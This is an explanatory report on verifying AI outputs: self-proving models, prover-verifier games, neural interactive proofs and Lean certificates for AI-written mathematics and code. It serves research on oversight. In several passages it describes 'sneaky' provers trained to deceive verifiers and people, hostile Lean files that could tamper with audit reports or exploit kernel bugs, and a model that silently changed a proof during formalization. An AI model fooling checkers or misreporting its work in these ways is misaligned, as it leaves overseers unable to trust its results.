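The protocol of Li and colleagues is the least exposed, because Bob does not have to judge whether any subclaim is true. He solves a linear program and draws a random number, and for a simple rule such as a majority vote, an auditor could do both with trusted software. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) makes the related general point that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees, because the verifier can play the opponent's part. This takes little computation when the part consists of random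 sampling, but in doubly-efficient debate the verifier would have to go through the whole computation.

Random sampling can't catch a mistake that the models share with the person who judges the last subclaim. In these theorems, the correct answer is whatever that person judges it to be, so a false claim that the person believes counts as true.

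## Can a model be trained to prove its own answers?

A complete proof system guarantees that some prover can convince the verifier of every correct answer, but a trained model may not be that prover. A model may output the right greatest common divisor almost every time and still fail to output the two numbers that certify it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model *Self-Proving* if it usually convinces a fixed verifier that its answer is right. Their verifier is an ordinary program that people wrote and proved sound, and only the prover learns. Other researchers also train the verifier, which extends the idea to tasks where nobody can write such a program, but they usually lose the proof of soundness.

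### Verifiability

Let μ be the distribution that the questions come from, such as random pairs of whole numbers. Draw a question x from μ, let the model P output an answer y, and let the verifier V question the model about y. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that V accepts:

ver(P) = Pr[V accepts y after questioning P], for x drawn from μ and y drawn from P(x).

A model is β-Self-Proving if its verifiability is at least β.

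V's soundness is a worst-case guarantee, so it covers every question and every prover, even one with a copy of V's code. Verifiability is an average over μ, so it can fall when the questions change, for instance if users enter longer numbers than the model saw in training. V then rejects more answers, but the chance that it accepts any given wrong answer stays below the same limit.

Accuracy is an average too. If a model gets 90% of algebra questions right, a student with one answer in hand can't tell whether it is one of the 10% that are wrong. With V, the student can check that answer.

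High verifiability also implies high accuracy. Let α be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and let s be V's soundness error, the largest probability with which V accepts a wrong answer. V can accept a correct answer, which happens with probability at most α, or a wrong one, which happens with probability at most s. So β ≤ α + s, and therefore

α ≥ β − s.

If the verifier V has a soundness error of one in a million and accepts 96% of a model's answers, the model is right at least 95.9999% of the time. An auditor can estimate the acceptance rate, β, by running V on the model's answers to a sample of questions, without knowing any of the correct answers. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high acceptance rate, because a model can be right every time and never produce a certificate.

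The argument also works for answers that only need to be close. In an example from Amit and colleagues, a user asks for the number of primes up to some number below a billion and might accept any count within a fixed distance of the true one. If V accepts an answer outside that distance with probability at most s, the model's answer is close enough with probability at least β − s.

As with Blum and Kannan's program checkers, V must also need less computation than the honest prover.

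### Learning from accepted transcripts

A *transcript* records the model's answer, the verifier's questions and the model's replies in one exchange. For the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the transcript is 18 followed by 4 and −5, because that verifier asks no questions. *Transcript Learning* trains a model on transcripts that the verifier has accepted.

The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, digit or other small unit. For each token s on the prover's side of an example transcript, let αₛ be the probability that the model assigns to it, given everything before it. The training step changes the model's parameters θ by

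θ ← θ + λ · (∏ αₛ) · (∑ ∇ log αₛ),

where λ is a small step size and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as θ changes. The product is the probability that the model reproduces the whole of the prover's side. Multiplying it by the gradient of its logarithm gives the gradient of the probability itself. On average, then, each step raises the model's *agreement*, the probability that its transcript matches the example. V accepts every example, so the model's verifiability is at least as high as its agreement.

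This lower bound can be loose. The pairs 4 and −5 and −7 and 9 both certify 18, for example. If the examples used each pair half the time, no model could have an agreement above 1/2 on this question, even if V accepted everything it produced. It is therefore better for the examples to always use the same certificate for the same question.

If the honest prover is efficient, as in the doubly efficient proofs described earlier, the developer can simply run it to get accepted transcripts. If certificates are hard to find, the developer may be able to work backwards. For example, Pratt's certificate for a prime n requires factoring n − 1. A developer can instead multiply some chosen primes and add 1, repeating with different choices until the result is prime. The certificate for that prime is already partly known. But Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns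 specific to the generator and do worse on primes from other sources.

They prove that Transcript Learning works under four assumptions:

- The agreement is a concave function of the parameters, so that gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor local maximum.
- The gradient of each log αₛ has length at most L.
- Some setting of the parameters, of length at most B, has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
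- The prover sends at most C tokens in total.

Training on 4C²B²L²/ε² transcripts then gives a model whose expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε. A certificate twice as long may need four times as many examples, so short certificates help with training the prover as well as with auditing. As Amit and colleagues acknowledge, the concavity assumption doesn't generally hold for neural networks, so the theorem describes an idealised case and doesn't guarantee anything about a real model.

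### Learning from the verifier's verdicts

A developer who has no example transcripts can still train the model using V. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF), the model answers a question drawn from μ, a simulated V sends its queries, and the model replies. If V accepts, the training step makes every token the model produced slightly more likely. If V rejects, the parameters don't change. Amit and colleagues prove that the average step points in the direction that raises verifiability fastest.

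A program like V can check millions of attempts with little compute, far more than human raters could. But it returns only pass or fail at the end, without showing where a failed proof went wrong. Like any pass-or-fail training, RLVF requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, so it makes sense to use Transcript Learning until some proofs pass and then switch to RLVF. Nobody has yet extended the convergence theorem to RLVF, which Amit and colleagues leave for future work.

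"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF). The training loop is much the same, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often checks the model's final answer against an answer key. A user with a new question has no key, so this training can make a model more accurate without making it Self-Proving.

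### The experiment with greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the greatest common divisor, using the two-number certificate from the start of this report. Their model was a small GPT, the type of network behind most language models, with 6.3 million parameters and no previous training on text. The inputs were pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000, drawn so that numbers from 1 to 10 were about as common as numbers from 1,000 to 10,000. The model read and wrote them in base 210, because earlier work had found that transformers learn this task better in a base with many prime factors. The training set had about one million sequences according to the main text, but about ten million according to the appendix.

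The table gives results on 1,000 pairs not in the training data. V's soundness error is zero here, so every proven answer is correct, and the last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Training method | Correct | Correct and proven | Correct but unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
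| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Training a model to prove its answers lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. The proofs were much harder to learn than the answers. With plain Transcript Learning, nearly two in five answers were correct but lacked a valid proof.

RLVF helped but was slow, taking four million iterations and more than a month on a single graphics processor, compared with 100,000 iterations for each kind of Transcript Learning. The paper's text reports a rise from 40% to 79.3% with RLVF, which doesn't quite match its other figures for the method.

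The best method added *annotations*, which are intermediate steps of the calculation. For 46 and 39, Euclid's method produces the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1, and its extended form ends with the certificate −11 and 13. The annotated examples include the first T steps of this calculation before the certificate. V reads only the last two numbers, so annotations make the proof easier to find without changing what V checks.

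Verifiability rose as T increased. A model that had only learned to copy out Euclid's method could prove its answer only for pairs that the method finishes within T steps. Amit and colleagues estimated the share of such pairs, and the models' verifiability exceeded it at every value of T. The models must therefore have learned something that carried over to longer calculations, though the experiment doesn't show what.

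With annotations, a user who submits 1,000 pairs can expect about 960 proven answers. Of the other 40, about 14 are wrong and 26 are right but unproven. V rejects all 40, and the user can ask the model again or run Euclid's method on those pairs.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce certificates, but not that a network is needed, since Euclid's method could have handled all 1,000 pairs. Each task also required its own model, and a single model that proves answers to many different verifiers remains future work. Systems that write formal mathematical proofs, covered in the next section, come closer to that.

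### Prover-verifier games

If nobody can write a verifier for a task, a developer can try to train one, but the verifier may learn to rely on signs of a correct answer that a prover can fake. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by training the verifier against a prover. The verifier is trained to give a high probability to the right answer, while the prover is trained to make the verifier give a high probability to "yes", even when the right answer is "no".

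Whether this produces a useful verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. A small example based on theirs shows why. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is "yes" if it is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can always send a blank, but it can send "1" only if the input is 1 and "0" only if the input is 0. The message "1" therefore acts as a certificate that the answer is "yes".

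Suppose the prover commits first, and the verifier then picks its best response. If the prover reports the input truthfully, the verifier answers every question correctly. On input 0 it gives "yes" a probability of zero, so the prover's loss, −log 0, is infinite. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier's best response is to give each answer a probability of 1/2, and the prover's loss is −log ½, or one bit, on every input. The prover therefore does better by sending the blank, and at equilibrium the verifier learns nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

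The logarithm penalizes the truthful strategy especially heavily, but a milder loss wouldn't solve the problem. If the prover's reward were the average probability of "yes", both strategies would earn 1/2, so training wouldn't favor the truthful one.

Now suppose the verifier first commits to answering "yes" to the message "1" and "no" to anything else. On input 1, the prover's best response is to send the certificate, "1". On input 0, no message available to the prover gets a "yes". The verifier is always right, so it can't improve by changing its strategy. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier has a perfectly sound and complete strategy available and commits before the question is revealed, the equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols.

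The timing of the question matters because a verifier that chose its strategy after seeing the question could pick the constant answer that happens to be right. If both players commit to their strategies at the same time, before the question is revealed, the good protocols are still equilibria, but so are some bad ones. For example, if the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send informative ones.

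A handwritten checker such as LEDA's always moves first in this sense, because its code is fixed before any prover responds to it. Training the prover and verifier together only approximates this order. Working out how a prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues alternated updates between the two networks and then tested whether the result was robust.

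In the main test, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could see only part of the image, so it depended on the prover for where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like one.

The researchers tested the trained verifier by freezing it and continuing to train the prover against it. In a second test, they removed the prover and optimised the messages directly to get them accepted. The verifier accepted every true claim, and it rejected all the false claims in the first test and 99% in the second. Another verifier, trained alongside a prover that always argued for the correct answer, rejected none of the false claims in either test, because it had learned to accept whatever the prover argued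 for.

These are the best results from four training runs, measured at the point where the verifier did best, and its performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues also note that their search may have missed false proofs that the verifier would accept. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence of soundness than a proof would be.

### The cost of legibility

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied a prover-verifier game to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a prover to write correct solutions that a smaller verifier would accept when in a "helpful" role, and convincing wrong ones when in a "sneaky" role. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover's training used no human judgements. But the prover also got better at deceiving people, who became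 worse at judging the sneaky solutions.

Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues named this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* is trained only to get the right answer and is then frozen. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one. The verifier trains on both kinds of output. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases where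 the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every translation with a correct answer and rejects every solution with a wrong one.

The experiment used Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, as the solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2 1.5B as the verifier. The training set had 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single prover trained with roughly Kirchner's method was right only 22.3% of the time.

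That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the single prover had to write its proof without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of its loss. The translator's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and any model that copies answers that reliably will be about as accurate as the solver.

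An auditor cares more about whether the translations make wrong answers easier to catch, but there is little evidence that they do. The translations became shorter and more structured, and in the second round of training the sneaky translator needed more steps to find arguments that fooled the verifier. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations more easily.

### Conversations between neural networks

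In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. That message can serve as an ordinary certificate, so in theory these games cover only problems in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the networks exchange several messages, which in theory extends the range to PSPACE, as in Shamir's theorem. In another version, the verifier questions two provers that can't communicate, which extends the range further, to problems whose certificates may be exponentially long.

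They also find a gap in the earlier theory. Anil and colleagues assume that an error-free verifier is available, but most interactive proofs allow a small chance of error. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without such restrictions, an equilibrium of the earlier game need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa.

Their own game replaces the average loss with a worst-case one. Suppose a verifier can be fooled on one question in 10,000 and is right on all the others. Its average error is tiny, but it is not sound, because a prover can always deceive it on that question. The verifier's loss is now its highest error rate on any question whose answer is "yes", plus its highest error rate on any question whose answer is "no". With this loss, the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first are exactly the valid interactive proofs.

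Nobody can measure a verifier's worst case over all questions from a finite data set. One option is to train for good average performance and hope that good worst-case performance follows. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that it does if two conditions hold. The worst error in the data must be close to the worst error overall, and the verifier with the best average must also do nearly as well as possible on the hardest examples in the data. Neither condition is guaranteed. The other option is to add an adversary that searches for the questions the verifier handles worst, but this works only if the adversary can find them.

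The first experiment used network isomorphism, with 10,000 networks of about ten points each and a verifier too small to solve the problem alone. When the verifier and prover could exchange several messages, the verifier became nearly perfect at recognising isomorphic pairs, while the other formats didn't help. The verifier can send the prover a random point from one network and request the matching point in the other, which is impossible if only the prover sends messages.

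In the second experiment, which was closer to practical auditing, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program matched a description in ordinary language. For each task, Hammond and Adam-Day took human-written solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini was the verifier, and both were trained for eight rounds. Conversation with one or two provers raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most formats had fewer such cases than the lone verifier, and the format with two separate provers had the fewest.

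Part of that advantage probably came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier rejected too many programs because it was trained only on its own correct guesses. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the average accuracy of the conversation formats changed little. The experiments also didn't use the worst-case training methods from the theory, so they are better evidence of the benefit of conversation than of soundness. Both models are now well behind the best ones, and a stronger prover could be more helpful or more deceptive.

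Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method as a safety guarantee. They also point out that these games partly train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that might work on people too.

### How many examples does a learned verifier need?

A *reasoning trace* is a step-by-step solution, usually in ordinary language. In 2025, Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and colleagues studied how many examples a learner needs to find a reliable verifier for such traces. The number depends heavily on whether the verifier must be reliable only on traces like those in its training data, or on any trace a prover might write.

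Reliability on familiar traces follows from a standard argument in learning theory. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It sees m random traces, each labelled valid or invalid, and picks any candidate that judges all of them correctly. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of traces gets through all m with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them gets through is less than |H| · e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

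m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

If 1,000 bits are enough to describe each candidate verifier, about 70,000 labelled traces give 99% confidence that the learned verifier is wrong at most 1% of the time. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the same formula gives about a trillion traces. Large networks often learn from far fewer, but the formula then doesn't guarantee their error rate, so it has to be measured on fresh examples.

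Either way, the 1% applies only to traces from the same source as the training data. A prover trained to get its traces accepted is a different source and may learn to exploit a flaw that ordinary traces rarely reveal, such as the one in LEDA's matching checker.

For the stronger goal, a verifier fails on a problem if it rejects any correct trace or accepts any wrong one. If the training data lists every correct trace for each problem, any other trace must be wrong, so the learner can in principle tell whether a candidate verifier fails. The formula then applies unchanged, with m counting problems instead of traces. The chosen verifier fails on at most a share ε of problems, and on the rest no prover can get a wrong trace accepted, however strange the trace is. The problems themselves must still come from the same source as before.

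Complete lists are realistic only if each problem has few correct traces, for example because the steps must follow a fixed format. A correct solution in ordinary language can take countless forms, and the learner usually sees only one.

Suppose there are a million equally common forms of argument, and at most one of them is invalid. A verifier that accepts everything needs no training and is wrong on at most one trace in a million. But a prover that finds the invalid form can make it accept an invalid argument every time. If the verifier is trained only on correct traces, any form it hasn't seen could be the invalid one, so it must reject all unseen forms to be sound against every trace. After m examples, it still rejects a correct trace with probability about (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵐ, so it needs about 4.6 million examples to bring that down to 1%.

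## How much do formal proofs certify in AI-written mathematics and code?

Each model that learned to prove greatest common divisors had its proofs checked by a verifier written for that one task. A *formal proof* is written in a language so precise that a program can check every step, so a single verifier can check proofs of any statement expressed in that language. Acceptance certifies only that statement, so an auditor still has to ask whether it is the right statement and whether the verifier is sound.

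### Proof-carrying code

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee used formal proofs to let an operating system run programs from untrusted sources. They tested the method on packet filters, which inspect data arriving from a network and decide what to keep. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory a filter may read. The filter's author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, a combination Necula and Lee called *proof-carrying code*.

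Suppose every packet is at least 64 bytes long, with the bytes numbered from 0, and a filter may read only inside the packet. A trusted program lists the condition that makes each instruction in the filter safe. For an instruction that reads byte 12, the condition is that 12 < n for every packet length n ≥ 64. This has a one-line proof. If someone alters the instruction to read byte 70, the condition becomes 70 < n for every n ≥ 64. That is false for n = 64, so no valid proof of it exists. The check works regardless of who wrote the filter or whether anyone tampered with it.

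Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds, after which the filter ran at full speed with no further checks. Finding the proofs was the hard part. The proofs showed only that a filter satisfied the policy, which is true even of a filter that discards every packet.

### One theorem in Lean

Most AI-written formal proofs now use Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant. A *proof assistant* is a system for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Lean's users maintain a large shared library called Mathlib.

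Lean defines addition of natural numbers by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + (k + 1) = (a + k) + 1. So n + 0 = n holds by definition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

1. Lean translates the first line into its core language and fills in what the author left out, for example that 0 is a natural number here. In the core language, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type.
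2. The remaining lines are a script for building such an object. For n = 0, both sides compute to 0, and `rfl` records that they are equal. For k + 1, the script may assume `ih`, a proof that 0 + k = k. Adding one to both sides gives (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1, and by the second rule the left side is 0 + (k + 1).
3. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, receives the finished object and checks that it has the type given by the statement. It ignores how the script found the object.
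4. The command `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption that the proof uses.

If the statement had been 0 + n = n + 1, the kernel would have computed 0 and 1 for the two sides of the first case, n = 0, and rejected the proof. The certificate proves the theorem for infinitely many numbers in four lines.

A language model or anything else can write the script, because a faulty script will only be rejected. But compiling is not enough for acceptance, since an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step and Lean will compile the file with a warning. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026), which has a language model write Lean proofs, therefore rejects any file that contains `sorry` or its equivalent `admit`. An author can also declare the desired theorem as an axiom, so a common rule is to allow only Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and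 `Quot.sound`.

A failed search doesn't show that a statement has no proof. Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that if a set of provable statements is undecidable, any search that always stops will fail to find proofs for infinitely many of them, however good the model that proposes the proofs.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. By 9 October the repository's README listed 719 manuscripts.

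About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics have Lean formalizations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns in its README, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Even for formalized results, the review can be incomplete. Kang and Kim found the review status "unchecked" in OpenAI's catalogue of formalizations. The catalogue includes a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. That result and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects were the two exceptions to the procedure OpenAI used for the rest.

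A Lean file in a family doesn't necessarily prove the family's main result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having a formalized main result, based on the repository's files and descriptions, without compiling the files. One of the 19 is a claimed method for multiplying n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, fewer than any previously known method. Five other families had Lean proofs only of companion results or supporting lemmas, so counting Lean files would overstate how many main results had been formalized.

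Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or outside experts found the sign error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

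Independent confirmation has been slower. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and measured their proofs. This is evidence that the files build outside OpenAI, but Aryal did not review what the theorems mean. Aryal also found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Redundant steps make a proof harder to learn from, but they don't make it invalid.

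Some results had a certificate before anyone understood the proof. One family of results claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, written the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) reported that this proof had a Lean certificate and that apparently nobody had understood it, or almost any of the others. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career on the conjecture, found the manuscript unclear and full of references to earlier work whose relevance it didn't explain.

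When there is no Lean proof, the usual alternative to human reviewers is a learned verifier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking tool based on language models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, after twelve rounds of checks by other leading models had found nothing. The people presenting the tool chose these cases, so its error rate can't be estimated from them, but the Manin case shows that repeated checks by language models can all miss the same error.

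OpenAI has also announced at least one result that outsiders can't check, because only readers it chose can see the proof. On 26 October it claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, a basic part of modern physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists were deciding when to release it.

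### When the verifier is wrong

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. A soundness bug may let someone prove a false statement such as 0 = 1, from which any other statement follows. Lean's developers fixed soundness bugs in versions 4.32.1 and 4.34.0.

Such a bug rarely affects a proof written in good faith, because exploiting one usually takes an odd construction that mathematicians have no reason to write. But a model trained on the kernel's verdicts could learn to write one, just as the prover could learn to return LEDA's invented edges. An auditor should therefore recheck important proofs with a corrected version of Lean. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, accepts community proofs under Lean 4.19.0, which is older than both fixes. A proof that exploits one of the bugs could pass there, unless the bugs were introduced after that version.

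A better safeguard is a second checker that someone else wrote from scratch. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, written in Lean itself, can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in both programs. This helps only as far as the two checkers' mistakes differ. Two kernels that correctly implement the same flawed rule will accept the same false theorem, and neither will reject a false axiom that the author declared openly.

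The auditor must also control how the check runs. A Lean file can execute code while Lean compiles it, so a hostile file might interfere with the report the auditor reads. It might also prove a different statement under the expected theorem name. OpenFrontiers runs each submission in a fresh environment without network access and takes the statement from its own stored copy. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs uses a tool called Comparator to check that each proof establishes the original statement and uses only permitted axioms.

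### A proof of the wrong statement

Checking a proof does not help if the formal statement is not what its author meant. Suppose someone formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem as "no natural numbers a, b, c and n with n > 2 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The author will probably notice when no proof turns up. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If two conditions of a theorem contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean's kernel accepts a short proof.

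OpenAI's collection contains a mismatch of this kind. One manuscript, on what it calls a hyperbolic obstruction, requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out the two-dimensional condition. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out the omission, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its notes on the formalization. Whether a missing condition matters depends on the form of the theorem. Leaving it out makes the theorem stronger if the theorem says that every such shape has some property, but weaker if it says only that such a shape exists.

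Careful people also make mistakes in formalizing statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians formalized the main statements of 50 papers by hand and reviewed them. Three rounds of checking with language models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven more, the formalization matched the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team confirmed the findings by hand and fixed the problems before releasing the data. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations by early October 2026.

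Since about one in five translations was still wrong after human review, the statement deserves more attention than the proof. It is also much shorter. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. The definitions behind a statement also need checking. The main theorem in a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results, and a tool described in LeanReviewBench narrows these down to 14 that a person should compare with the mathematics.

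OpenFrontiers gives each of its benchmark statements to two AI reviewers. One compares the statement with the original source clause by clause, and the other looks for loopholes that make it easy to prove or refute. Searching for loopholes makes good use of the fact that proofs are harder to find than to check, because a two-line proof of a famous open problem certifies that the formal statement is wrong.

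Even a valid formal proof of a faithfully translated statement doesn't show that the manuscript's own proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model switched to the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and the kernel accepted the result.

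The Lean formalization of OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, differs from the written paper in places. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's m-th derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. In another place, both the bound and the proof method differ.

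Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds as long as the formal statement expresses it correctly and Lean's kernel is sound. But a mathematician who uses the m + 4 lemma from the paper is relying on a result that Lean never checked.

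The same paper proves that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, and concludes that no automatic translator can be faithful for every text. As with the halting problem, this limit concerns arbitrary input. A reviewer can still send an ambiguous sentence back to be rewritten.

### Tests and proofs for code

Programmers usually check code with tests, which are inputs paired with correct outputs. Each test is a small recomputation whose answer somebody worked out in advance. Suppose a model writes a program that calls a year a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 4. The program would pass tests for 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. A proof that the program follows the full leap-year rule would have to cover every year, so no such proof exists for this program.

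Tests that accept wrong programs are common enough to distort published results. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks that researchers long used to compare language models. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded its tests about eightyfold. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong. GPT-4 is long out of date, but that error rate depends as much on the tests as on the model.

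Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring a function name or an error message that the task never mentioned. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. It examined the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the problems OpenAI didn't examine, since faulty tests are one reason models keep failing a problem. Here too, an imperfect checker is least reliable on the questions that look hardest, so a model's failures on them may reflect faulty tests rather than a lack of skill.

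A machine-checked proof removes both kinds of error relative to the specification, and models have become fairly good at writing such proofs. In the largest comparison, from September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus have automatic solvers that fill in many proof steps, whereas in Lean the author usually has to write more of the proof. The tasks also differed between languages, so the percentages don't rank the languages exactly.

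These figures are a year old and probably too low for the best current systems. On a related task from the same year, checking existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about twelve months. Recent progress in mathematics also suggests that the figures are too low. By 2 October 2026, Axiom Prover had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements from the *Annals*, and the next best entry had 34. Proving a program correct often takes less mathematical insight than proving a theorem from a leading journal, though it can involve far more cases.

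Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications. In ordinary programming, the customer describes the program in plain language, and someone must turn that description into a formal specification. If the model does this too, it can choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. For example, a specification for sorting that tests only the order allows a program that always returns an empty list. In 2025 Zhe Ye and colleagues asked models to write the program, the specification and the proof for 189 tasks in Lean. Only about half of the best model's specifications were both sound and complete, meaning that they ruled out wrong outputs and allowed the right ones. Fewer than one proof in twenty succeeded on the first attempt, though newer models very likely do better. The quality of a specification is harder to track, because there is no kernel to check it.

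A person who knows the field can take responsibility for the specification and leave the rest to a model. Breen and colleagues describe a cryptographer who worked with Ax-Prover on an alternative definition of a quantity used to design ciphers. After two days on a laptop, they had a checked Lean proof and had found a subtle gap in the original informal argument. The model made formalization easy enough to be worthwhile, but the cryptographer still had to judge whether the definition was the right one.

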